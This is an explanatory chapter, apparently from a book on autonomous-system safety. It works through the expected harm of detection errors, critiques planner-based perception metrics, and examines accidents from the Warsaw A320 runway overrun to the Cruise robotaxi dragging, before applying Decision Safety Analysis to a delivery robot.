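Suppose a car approaches a junction where a cyclist is present 10 percent of the time. All figures in this example are invented. The car's detector, which is better than the one in the earlier junction example, misses 2 percent of cyclists and reports a cyclist at 5 percent of empty junctions. The car enters if it believes the way is clear and stops otherwise.

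If the car enters when a cyclist is there, the chance of a collision is 50 percent, because the cyclist may brake or swerve in time. The severity of that collision is 100. If the car stops when no cyclist is there, the chance of a rear-end collision is 1 percent and its severity is 10.

| Real state | Belief | Share of approaches | Action | Average harm | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
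| Cyclist | Cyclist | 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 | Stops | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | Clear | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 | Enters | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | **0.1** |
| Clear | Cyclist | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | Stops | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | **0.0045** |
| Clear | Clear | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | Enters | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.1045 per approach. False alarms are more than twenty times as frequent as misses, yet misses account for about 96 percent of the harm. (The zero in the first row is a simplification. Another car can also run into one that stops for a real cyclist, but a false belief is not to blame for that.)

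If the engineers make the detector more sensitive, halving the miss rate and doubling the false-alarm rate, the misses contribute 0.1 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.05 and the false alarms contribute 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The total falls 44 percent, to 0.059. But the car's belief is now true on only 90.9 percent of approaches, down from 95.3 percent, so a team that chose between the two detectors by accuracy would pick the original, more dangerous one.

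By the same arithmetic, the false-alarm rate could rise to about 60 percent before the more sensitive detector lost its advantage, although nobody would want to ride in a car with that many false alarms. Such a calculation counts only the harms the analyst includes, and this one leaves out delay.

On a fast road with traffic close behind, the more sensitive detector becomes the more dangerous choice. If a needless stop has a 20 percent chance of causing a rear-end collision with a severity of 50, its average harm is 10. False alarms then contribute 0.45 with the original detector and 0.9 with the more sensitive one, far more than misses contribute with either detector.

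The sum also includes unsafe actions based on true beliefs. Suppose a software bug makes the car enter 1 percent of the time when it has correctly detected a cyclist. That adds 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.049, about half as much as all the misses of the original detector. If the bug also makes the car ignore 1 percent of its false alarms, it very slightly reduces the harm from needless stops. This accidental benefit offsets some of the added harm in the total, so analysts also need to look at the separate contributions.

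### Errors that persist

The miss rate in the junction example is the rate per approach. Testers often measure it per frame, meaning per camera image or laser scan, and the two rates can be very different. Suppose a detector misses a cyclist in 10 percent of frames, and the car records ten frames as it approaches. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the cyclist in all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the errors are fully correlated, the detector misses the cyclist in either all ten frames or none, so the chance is 10 percent.

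Partial correlation can be nearly as bad. Suppose the detector never recognises recumbent bicycles, which make up 5 percent of all bicycles, and misses other bicycles independently in about 5.3 percent of frames. Its average miss rate is again 10 percent. The chance that it misses a bicycle in ten frames in a row is about 5 percent, and almost all of those cases are recumbent bicycles.

Real perception errors can persist for many seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that missed a car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, or about 160 frames in a row at ten frames a second. The detector missed 44 percent of cars overall on that dataset, so if its errors were independent, the probability of such a run would be about 10⁻⁵⁷. A car counted as missed if no detection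 lay within 2 metres of it, so the detector may have registered something nearby. In another recording, a phantom object stayed roughly 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds.

How long phantom cars persist can change which system is better. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, the CenterPoint system produced 40,172 phantom cars and the AB3DMOT system produced 36,239. But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer, and responding to them would have meant about 50 percent more needless braking in total. On a second dataset, CenterPoint's phantoms would have led to more braking, so the results don't establish that either system is better in general.

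The decision rule affects how errors in separate frames combine. If a car stops whenever any of ten frames shows a cyclist, independent errors are unlikely to make it miss one. But with a 5 percent false-alarm rate per frame, the same car will stop on about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of approaches to an empty junction. A very brief error may have no noticeable effect. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the example of a sensing system that misses a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead once and detects it a tenth of a second later.

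Sensor errors can also be correlated. The same paper proposes three separately engineered subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. It calls two subsystems *c-approximately independent* if the chance that both fail is at most c times the product of their separate failure rates. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, the majority vote misses it with probability at most 3cp². For p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, this bound is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The paper concludes that testers could check each subsystem on about 100,000 examples instead of checking the whole system on about a billion.

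This saving depends on c. If the subsystems always failed together, c would be 100,000 and voting would achieve nothing. Showing by testing that c is no more than 10 would mean showing that joint failures occur at most once in a billion examples, which takes about as much data as the method was meant to save. The paper's case for a low c rests on a plausible physical argument rather than a measurement: bad weather tends to make cameras miss objects, but it tends to make lidar detect objects that aren't there.

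### Scoring an error by the action it causes

The usual score for object detectors is *average precision*, which combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Missing a distant parked car lowers this score as much as missing a car braking just ahead. Several researchers have therefore proposed scoring an error by its effect on the *planner*, the software that chooses the vehicle's path.

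*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* offers an early definition. Let Q(s, a) be the quality of action a in state s, and let π(s) be the action with the highest quality in that state. If the sensed state is ŝ, sensing is *ε-accurate* when

Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε

The car chooses its action based on the sensed state, but under the definition, the quality of that action depends on the real state. Suppose a cyclist is present, and waiting has a quality of −1 while entering has a quality of −50. If the software misses the cyclist, the car enters, and the quality of its action is 49 lower than if it had waited. If the software places the cyclist a metre from the true position and the car still waits, the error does not reduce the quality of its action.

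No sensing system can meet this standard all the time, so the paper allows a small probability of failure, δ, with different values for gross and mild errors. The paper calls a system that stays within these limits "probably approximately correct".

Strictly speaking, this definition covers ride comfort. For safety, the paper uses the safety-critic misses and ghosts described earlier, which also depend on consequences. Neither test can detect an unsafe action that the car takes when its belief is true. If the quality function is wrong, the car drives badly even though its sensing passes both tests.

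Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, turned the idea into a score for detectors. They trained a neural network on recorded driving to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds or so, as a probability for each 0.3-metre square of the road. They then ran it twice, once with the real objects and once with the detected ones. For each moment, they compared the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

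D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

P is the prediction from the real objects, and Q is the prediction from the detected ones. The *planning KL-divergence*, or PKL, is the sum over time of the KL divergence between P and Q. It is zero if the detection errors do not change the plan.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are only two possible positions and the planner assigns a 90 percent probability to driving on and 10 percent to stopping. A phantom in the road reverses these probabilities, so the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. A phantom behind a fence leaves them unchanged, so the divergence is zero.

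Philion and colleagues found that deleting nearby or fast-moving cars from the data produced a higher PKL than deleting distant or slow ones. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a hand-designed score based on average precision, hardly differed. Most of the errors that PKL ranked worst included false alarms close to the car. In the worst case, a phantom made the truck ahead appear to be reversing. The best-ranked case also contained several phantom pedestrians, but they made no difference because the car was waiting at a traffic light.

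Philion and colleagues also asked people online which errors looked more dangerous in scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed. People sided with PKL in 79 percent of 730 responses. The researchers doubted that all the participants understood the task, and the result shows that PKL matches people's intuition, not that it predicts collisions.

Li and Yang object that the size of a change in the plan is a poor guide to the harm it causes. If a car's software puts a traffic cone in the wrong place, the car may take a wide, harmless detour around where it believes the cone is. It may also swerve slightly and hit the real cone, which does more damage even though the plan changes less.

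One proposed measure of an error is based on how it changes the planner's comparison between actions. In one example, a car 2 metres wide drives along the middle of a road 6 metres wide. A cone stands 2 to 3 metres to one side of the centre line, but the software places it 0 to 1 metre from the line, in the car's path. Hitting a cone carries a penalty of 10 and braking hard a penalty of 5. Driving on would actually miss the cone and incur no penalty, so it is the better choice by 5. The 2-metre error reverses the decision, because driving on now appears to carry a penalty of 10 and braking appears better by 5. If the software had instead placed the cone near the opposite edge of the road, the error would have been 5 metres, but driving on would still have appeared better.

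Li and Yang therefore split an error into a planning-critical part, which shifts the comparison, and a planning-invariant part, which doesn't. In the example with the 2-metre error, a third of the error is planning-critical. Ten human drivers who compared pairs of scenes agreed with this measure rather than PKL 61 percent of the time, a modest margin.

Both scores depend on the planner used. Li and Yang warn against comparing scores from different planners, so a team that changes its planner has to score its detector again.

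### Evidence from simulated collisions

The main evidence against planner-based scores is a direct test in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023). The paper reports results for 16 detectors, each run with the same driving software on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. It measures how closely each score tracked the number of collisions, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The result was 0.907 for NDS and 0.903 for ordinary average precision, but 0.770 and 0.653 for two planner-based scores, which measured how far the planned path moved.

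This is a serious result, but it covers one planner and did not include PKL. The two scores measure a change in the plan, so their weakness is expected if Li and Yang's objection is right. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each tested halfway through training and at the end. In a group of such mixed quality, the better detectors probably do better at nearly everything, so average precision will track collisions well. The result is less useful for choosing between two good detectors with similar average precision. Average precision with extra weight for nearby objects predicted collisions best, at 0.955, and it does not require a planner.

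Some later measures also work without a planner. The one in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the detected outline covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. NDS gives the same score whether the software places a truck 2 metres too far away or 2 metres too close. The first error may make the car brake too late, while the second usually makes it brake early.

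Liao and colleagues average their check with NDS. In their earlier simulation study, the combined score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for NDS alone and 0.699 for average precision. These figures are not comparable with those of Schreier and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.903 for average precision, so the results depend heavily on the detectors and the simulation. The check alone is also biased, because it gives a full score to an outline that is too large or too close, which could cause needless braking.

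A training result is more persuasive. When Liao and colleagues used a related measure to train SparseDrive, a system that learns perception and planning together, its collision rate fell by nearly 30 percent.

Two papers from 2025 change how detection errors are scored. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* separates safe from unsafe misdetections and scores only objects in view that significantly affect planning. *EPSM* scores object detection and lane detection together, which makes sense because a stopped car is much more dangerous in the vehicle's own lane than at the roadside. On a dataset of accidents, *EPSM* identified safety-critical errors that the usual accuracy scores did not capture, though this is an easier test than predicting collisions.

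Kaul and colleagues use physical units instead of an abstract score. For a phantom object, they calculate the braking it would call for:

a = (v − v₀)² / (2 × (R − (v − v₀) × t))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the phantom's speed, R is the distance to it and t is the reaction time. A car travelling at 8 metres per second, with a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, would have to brake at about 1.4 metres per second squared. Multiplying the average braking by the phantom's duration gives the speed lost to unnecessary braking. The result was 7.2 metres per second, or about 26 kilometres per hour, for the phantom that lasted 19 seconds.

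The measure for a missed object is the hardest braking needed at any moment. Because both vehicles were slowing to a stop, the car that went undetected for 16 seconds required braking of no more than 2.4 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle. In another case, braking for a missed car would have taken the maximum of 10 metres per second squared, but a gentle lane change would also have avoided the car.

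Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues set for critical errors. The remaining errors still include many harmless ones, because the method checks whether two vehicles could physically meet but ignores lanes. On nuScenes, about 90 percent of the missed cars rated critical were not in the car's path.

The speed losses are not literal either. One phantom scored 200 metres per second, more than any road car could lose. The recorded car never slows down for the phantom, so the calculation keeps adding braking that a real car would already have finished. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find recordings that deserve a closer look, not to certify that a car is safe.

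## Accidents in which a vehicle or spacecraft acted on a false belief

Engineers use recorded drives and simulations to estimate the effects of a false belief. After an accident, investigators can sometimes determine those effects from flight recorders or vehicle logs, which preserve both the sensor readings and the software's commands. The software held a false belief in each of the five accidents below, but in several of them a bad rule or people's decisions mattered at least as much.

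| Accident | Real state | System's belief | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, 1993 | An airliner was rolling along the runway on one main landing leg | It had not landed | Kept spoilers and reverse thrust locked | It ran off the runway and two people died |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | The lander was about 40 metres up | It had touched down | Shut down the engines | The impact destroyed it |
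| Schiaparelli, 2016 | The lander was about 3.7 kilometres up | It was below ground level | Switched off the thrusters | The impact destroyed it |
| Tempe, 2018 | A pedestrian was walking into the car's path | The object ahead would not cross its path | Drove on | The pedestrian died |
| San Francisco, 2023 | A woman was under the car | Something had hit the car's side | Pulled over | It dragged her about 6 metres |

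Public investigators examined the Warsaw and Tempe accidents. For Schiaparelli, the European Space Agency (ESA) set up an inquiry board that included outside experts. The technical account of the San Francisco accident comes from consultants the robotaxi company hired.

### Warsaw: an airliner on one leg

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 carrying 70 people, ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw. A pilot and a passenger died. After landing, an airliner slows down using wheel brakes, spoilers that rise from the wings to reduce lift, and reversers that redirect engine thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers can be dangerous in flight, so the A320's software kept them locked until it registered that the aircraft was on the ground.

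The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions for unlocking the aircraft's thrust reversers and spoilers. The reversers needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each of the two main landing legs, enough to compress the shock absorbers. The spoilers needed either the same load or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both legs.

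The tower had reported wind from ahead and to the right. Other crews had also warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots flew faster than usual and banked to the right against the crosswind. But a weather front was crossing the airport, and the tower's wind data were out of date. At touchdown, the aircraft had a tailwind of 18 knots, against a limit of 10. As it passed 50 feet it was flying at 158.8 knots, almost 30 knots above the reference speed of 130. (The report gives the excess as 20 knots in one place and 30 in another, but its own figures support 30.)

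The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The nose wheel followed three seconds later, but the left landing gear did not register contact until nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition based on wheel speed, began working about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it.

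The software wrongly treated an aircraft with one leg on the runway as if it were still flying. The investigators did not find a faulty sensor, and the left shock absorber really was uncompressed. When the right leg bounced, the pilots mistakenly thought both legs were down, so they tried to brake when they could still have taken off again. They could not override the lock.

A rough calculation suggests that the aircraft might have stopped in time if its software had held a correct belief from first contact. The aircraft slowed at an average of 2.1 metres per second squared during its run along the ground. Slowing at that rate from 87 metres per second, its speed at first contact, it would have needed 87² / (2 × 2.1), or about 1,800 metres, and it had 2,030 metres left. The margin is thin, though, because there was water on the runway and three of the four main tyres were badly worn.

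The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the aircraft's design as a factor in their actions. It asked Airbus to study an emergency override. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2018) reports that Airbus instead reduced the required load from 6.3 tons to 2 tons. The aircraft is now less likely to miss a real landing, because a lightly loaded leg counts as being on the ground, but it has less protection against a false "landed" signal in flight.

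A way to override the computer can matter even when the condition it checks is sensible. In 2008, a tyre burst on a Learjet 60 during take-off in South Carolina, and the pilots tried to stop. Thomas explains that the burst had damaged the sensors on the landing gear, so the computer believed the aircraft was in flight. It ignored the pilots' commands for reverse thrust and increased forward thrust, and four people died.

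### Two Mars landers that "landed" too early

Software can also register a landing that has not happened. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction* attributes the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to this error. According to a review by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the lander extended its legs about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the movement made the touchdown sensors send a momentary signal, which the software stored. At about 40 metres, the software began to act on the touchdown sensors, treated the stored signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The lander hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour. It sent no data during its descent, so this is only the most probable explanation.

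Engineers had the information to prevent the accident. The JPL reviewers, quoted by Thomas, reported that tests of the legs had shown such false signals to be likely. Nobody changed the software's requirements afterwards, possibly because the mechanical engineers did not tell the software team in time. The problem would have been avoided if the software had cleared the stored signal before it began to act on the sensors.

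ESA's Schiaparelli lander made a similar error on 19 October 2016, through a longer chain of calculations. *ExoMars 2016*, by the agency's inspector general (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), reports the inquiry board's findings. Schiaparelli tracked which way it was pointing (its attitude) by adding up measurements of its own rotation. When its parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung back and forth faster than its instrument could measure.

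The instrument raised a flag to show that it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the software calculated as if the lander were turning steadily in one direction at the maximum measurable rate. Engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, which at 150 degrees per second, for example, would have added an error of only about 2 degrees. But the flag stayed up much longer, and by the end the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees. It showed the lander almost upside down when it was hanging normally under its parachute.

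This error did no harm for nearly a minute, until the lander switched on its radar. The radar correctly measured the distance to the ground along its beam, and the software converted this to a height:

altitude = measured distance × cos(angle from the vertical)

The cosine is 1 for a beam pointing straight down, but −0.97 for an angle of 165 degrees. The software therefore converted a measured distance of 3.7 kilometres into an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres, which placed Schiaparelli deep underground.

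The software compared the radar data with the motion data for more than five seconds and detected a mismatch. As with the delivery robot's rejected satellite readings, the mismatch did not show which source was wrong. The designers had planned only for a radar fault. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar data anyway and kept using the false attitude estimate.

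It then released the parachute because the calculated altitude was below the limit for doing so. The thrusters were supposed to stop when the lander's energy, a combination of height and speed, fell below a threshold. The negative height made this energy hugely negative, so the software switched off the thrusters as soon as it could. They had run for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. Schiaparelli fell for about 34 seconds and hit the surface at roughly 150 metres per second, or 540 kilometres per hour. (Thomas gives 300 kilometres per hour, but the inquiry's figure is the better one to use.)

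A check for negative altitude would have exposed the error, as would a check for whether the radar could be receiving echoes from the ground while supposedly pointing at the sky. The board recommended several such checks. It also recommended backup modes for landing with degraded data, because a lander that detects an impossible altitude still needs a way to land. The board thought Schiaparelli might still have landed safely if the software had used the radar to recalculate the lander's attitude.

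The board also traced the accident to decisions made long before launch. The computer model of the parachute left out the pulsing of its canopy, which was enough on its own to explain the fast swinging. Many of the descents simulated with JPL's own, more detailed model exceeded the instrument's limit. After the instrument was delivered, nobody tested how it behaved at that limit. A shortage of money led the project to give up backup electronics, and pressure to meet the launch date encouraged shortcuts in planning for faults.

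### Tempe: a pedestrian whose path the software never predicted

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the automated driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 miles per hour. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 29 metres.

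The software tracked Herzberg as an object until the collision, so it did not miss her in the simplest sense. It classified her first as a vehicle, then at different times as an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian. Each new classification erased her movement history, so the software kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. The newsletter article *Blind Spot* reports that 1.5 seconds before impact, the software was still planning to steer around her as if she were stationary.

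The system's belief became more accurate just before the collision, but its decision rule prevented the car from responding. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not avoid one within its braking limits. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking merely to reduce the force of a collision, and relied on the human operator to take over. *Blind Spot* explains that developers had disabled the emergency manoeuvres because the manoeuvres were known to be erratic.

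That rule probably made the collision much worse, because it kept the car from acting on a true belief that came late but still had some value. The car was travelling at about 40 miles per hour at that point. If it had started to brake at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would have reached Herzberg's position at about 22 miles per hour instead of 39. This estimate ignores the extra time she would have had to move.

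The rule also relied on an attentive operator, but the operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up again one second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

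Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the accident, the company had cut the number of operators in each test vehicle from two to one. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. Uber's estimate is plausible because the sensors had detected her early enough.

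### San Francisco: a robotaxi that moved after it had stopped

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Unlike the software in the Tempe accident, which never identified the pedestrian correctly, the robotaxi identified the woman but lost track of her when it hit her. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that, according to the engineering firm Exponent, the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan.

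Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit the pedestrian. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, she then dropped out of the lidar's view, and the car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

The car had stopped, and it would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed there. But its software classified the frontal collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay in place after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the kerb after a side impact, so it moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles per hour, with the woman underneath. It had also misjudged its position and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

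The car had evidence that could have corrected its belief. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The software had also tracked her up to the collision, so losing sight of her afterwards was no reason to conclude that she had gone.

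Even without better sensors, the dragging could have been prevented by a rule requiring the car to stay still after any collision in which a person might be under it, until a human has checked. This would sometimes leave a robotaxi blocking a lane, which could cause another collision on a fast road but seems a minor problem at low speed in a city.

The evidence is less independent than in the other cases. Cruise hired both Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which examined Cruise's dealings with regulators. Quinn Emanuel states in its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, that its clients included GM and that it did not interview government officials or assess the safety of the vehicles. Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. Koopman (2024) analyses the accident in detail but relies on the same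 two investigations. Exponent's main findings are still fairly credible because they count against the company that paid for them.

The aftermath of the accident also showed how much regulators can depend on a company to tell them what its vehicle did. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day, company representatives played or tried to play a full video for officials but did not point out the dragging, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

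### "No component failed"

Thomas instead attributes several of these accidents to requirements that were inadequate for the situation. In his view, the Warsaw aircraft, the Uber vehicle and both Mars landers operated as designed, so an analysis that looked only for broken parts would have found nothing to fix. The official reports support much of this. For example, the Schiaparelli board found no sign that the rotation instrument had malfunctioned and concluded that the software had performed as expected.

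But "operated as designed" covers different situations. Schiaparelli's flag lasted longer than the lander's designers expected, so the instrument did not match the design they had in mind. The board also found a harmless sign error in the software, caused by an incomplete requirement. At Warsaw, worn tyres made it easier for the aircraft to slide on the wet runway, although the commission considered the aircraft fit to fly.

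In Tempe, the description fits the ban on emergency braking much better than it fits the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian. Uber imposed the ban deliberately, but the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle by mistake. The NTSB treats that mistake as a limitation of an unfinished system whose risks Uber had not managed adequately. This difference affects the remedy, because a company can remove a bad rule in an afternoon but may need years to improve how well its software recognises pedestrians.

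Official causes also need some interpretation. The Polish commission and the NTSB both listed people's actions first, with good evidence. But replacing the Warsaw pilots would have left the lock in place on every other A320, and a new Uber operator would still have had the same dull task and no second person in the car.

### How common are these accidents?

These five accidents were chosen because someone documented a false belief in detail, so they can't show what proportion of accidents in general involve one. Thomas argues that accidents without a component failure have become more important since the 1970s. That may be true, but testing it would require classifying all accidents over the period consistently, including the unremarkable ones.

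A rate also requires a count of the times when nothing went wrong. The Warsaw aircraft had completed 6,721 flights. One accident in that many flights would be about 149 per million, more than a hundred times IATA's rate for all airline accidents in 2025. This is not a valid estimate for the A320, because the aircraft was selected for having crashed.

The ten-year crash history for the stretch of road in Tempe listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. This record could be misleading because it covered human drivers and didn't show how Uber's software would respond to someone crossing there at night.

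Even a complete list of accidents would undercount false beliefs, because many do no harm. The Schiaparelli board thought the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. The parachute model would still have been wrong and the software would still have accepted a negative altitude, but the board thought probably nobody would have discovered these flaws.

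## Decision Safety Analysis of each choice in each pair of states

One way for engineers to look for such flaws before an accident is Decision Safety Analysis (DSA), which Osborne and colleagues published in 2022. At each decision point, analysts work out the effect of every available option in each combination of real state and belief state. Osborne and colleagues had found plenty of research on programming and checking the decisions of autonomous systems, but it relied on the assumption that somebody already knew which decisions were safe.

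### The five steps

1. Analysts identify the environment variables that matter to the decision, such as whether there is a blind corner ahead. They take these from the operational domain model (ODM).
2. They identify the decision points and list the options at each one. An option can change only what the system controls, which for a delivery robot means its speed and direction.
3. They combine every option with every real state and every belief state. Each combination becomes a row in a table.
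4. They work out what would really happen in each row, and write up each harmful outcome as a hazardous scenario.
5. They look for mitigations. These can be design changes, such as adding a second kind of sensor, or safety requirements for the sensing, the decision software or the surrounding infrastructure.

After the second step, the analysts draw an *activity diagram*, a flow chart of the task that marks each understanding point, decision point and option. They also list the task's assumptions, such as that the battery is sufficiently charged.

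As part of the fifth step, analysts look for causes, because a row can show that a robot might ignore a corner but not why. Osborne and colleagues use a *HAZOP* (hazard and operability study), in which analysts apply guidewords such as "no", "late" and "other than" to each step of a design. For the step "check for blind corners", "no" would mean that the robot never checks, and "late" that it checks after reaching the corner. HAZOP-UML is a version for UML, a standard way of drawing software designs. In DSA, analysts apply the guidewords only to points in the diagram that could lead to a hazardous outcome.

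### The delivery robot at a blind corner

Osborne and colleagues tried the method on small robots they were developing to carry packages around a three-storey university building. A central server assigns the jobs, but each robot controls its own movement. The robots open doors and use the lift through the building management system. On the way, a robot may encounter a moving object, a static object, a forbidden zone, the lift, a doorway or a blind corner.

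In the published example, a robot approaches a blind corner (one it can't see around) with a static object in its path.

| Row | Corner there? | Robot believes so? | Option | Verdict | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Continue at current speed | Hazardous: collision | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Continue at reduced speed | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Take another route | Correct decision | 2, 3 |
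| 4 | Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Safe but inefficient | None |
| 5 | Yes | No | Continue at current speed | Hazardous | 4 |
| 6 | Yes | No | Continue at reduced speed | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | 5 |
| 7 | Yes | No | Take another route | **Safe, but rests on a false understanding** | 3 |
| 8 | Yes | No | Stop and wait | Safe but inefficient | None |
| 9 | No | Yes | Continue at current speed | **Safe, but rests on a planning bug** | 6 |
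| 10 | No | Yes | Continue at reduced speed | **Safe, but rests on a planning bug** | 6 |
| 11 | No | Yes | Take another route | **Safe, but rests on a planning bug** | 6 |
| 12 | No | Yes | Stop and wait | Potentially unsafe: sudden stop | 6 |
| 13 | No | No | Continue at current speed | Correct decision | None |
| 14 | No | No | Continue at reduced speed | **Safe, but rests on a planning bug** | None |

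Row 7 is the case mentioned earlier, in which the robot avoids a corner it doesn't know about because it happens to go another way.

The four rows with a "planning bug" differ more than the label suggests. In row 9, the robot keeps its speed although it believes there is a blind corner ahead. Its decision software has a serious fault, which the false belief hides. In row 10, the robot slows down for the corner it believes in, as it should. Its only error is the false belief, so the route planner is the wrong place to look for a bug. In row 14, the robot knows there is no corner but slows down anyway and loses a little time.

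Rows 9 to 12 are the false alarms, which Osborne and colleagues call "false negatives", and rows 5 to 8 are the misses.

The verdicts on stopping are inconsistent. Row 12 counts as potentially unsafe because the robot stops suddenly, perhaps with someone walking close behind. Rows 4 and 8 count as safe, although that person could just as easily walk into a robot that stops at a real corner. The published extract also omits the two cases where the robot correctly believes that there is no corner and either takes another route or stops. Stopping in that situation should have the same verdict as row 12, because the robot's belief doesn't change the risk to the person behind it.

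### From rows to requirements

The last column of the table refers to six safety requirements:

1. The robot takes blind corners into account when it plans a route.
2. It slows to 0.25 metres per second when it approaches one.
3. It gives audible and visible alerts when it approaches one.
4. The building management system enforces lower speeds near blind corners.
5. The robot is aware of blind corners on its planned path.
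6. The robot does not falsely detect blind corners.

Requirements 1 to 3 describe what the robot should do at a real corner, but the robot can follow them only at a corner it believes in. They can prevent the collision in row 1 but not the one in row 5. Row 7 lists requirement 3, but a robot that doesn't know about a corner has no reason to sound an alert there. (An alert won't move a box either, though it may help if the static object is a person.)

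Requirement 4 is probably the most valuable because it works even when the robot's own map is wrong. It still relies on the building system's belief about where the robot is, but the two systems are less likely to be wrong at the same time. The building system can't deal with temporary blind corners, such as a bag blocking the robot's view past a desk. Osborne and colleagues leave these to requirement 5. If a depth camera sees less far in one direction than a map of the building implies, the robot can infer that something is blocking its view.

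Row 2 rates a reduced speed as hazardous, but requirement 2 demands one. Whether they conflict depends on how much the robot slows down. Suppose it normally travels at 1 metre per second, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and first detects the object from half a metre away. At full speed it needs 1² / (2 × 0.5), or 1 metre, to stop, so it hits the object. At 0.8 metres per second it needs 64 centimetres, so it still hits the object, though more gently. At 0.25 metres per second it needs only about 6 centimetres. "Reduced speed" is therefore too vague to be a single option, and analysts should specify the speed before they rate it. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that such limits depend on a robot's size, speed and brakes, and leave the problem to later work.

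Requirements 5 and 6 conflict. As in the junction example, a more sensitive detector misses fewer real corners but reports more false ones. No real detector can fully satisfy both requirements, so engineers have to set a tolerable rate for each kind of error. They can't determine these rates from the table because it doesn't record how often each row occurs. Each row corresponds to one term of the expected-harm sum, without its probabilities.

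### The comparison with a full HAZOP-UML

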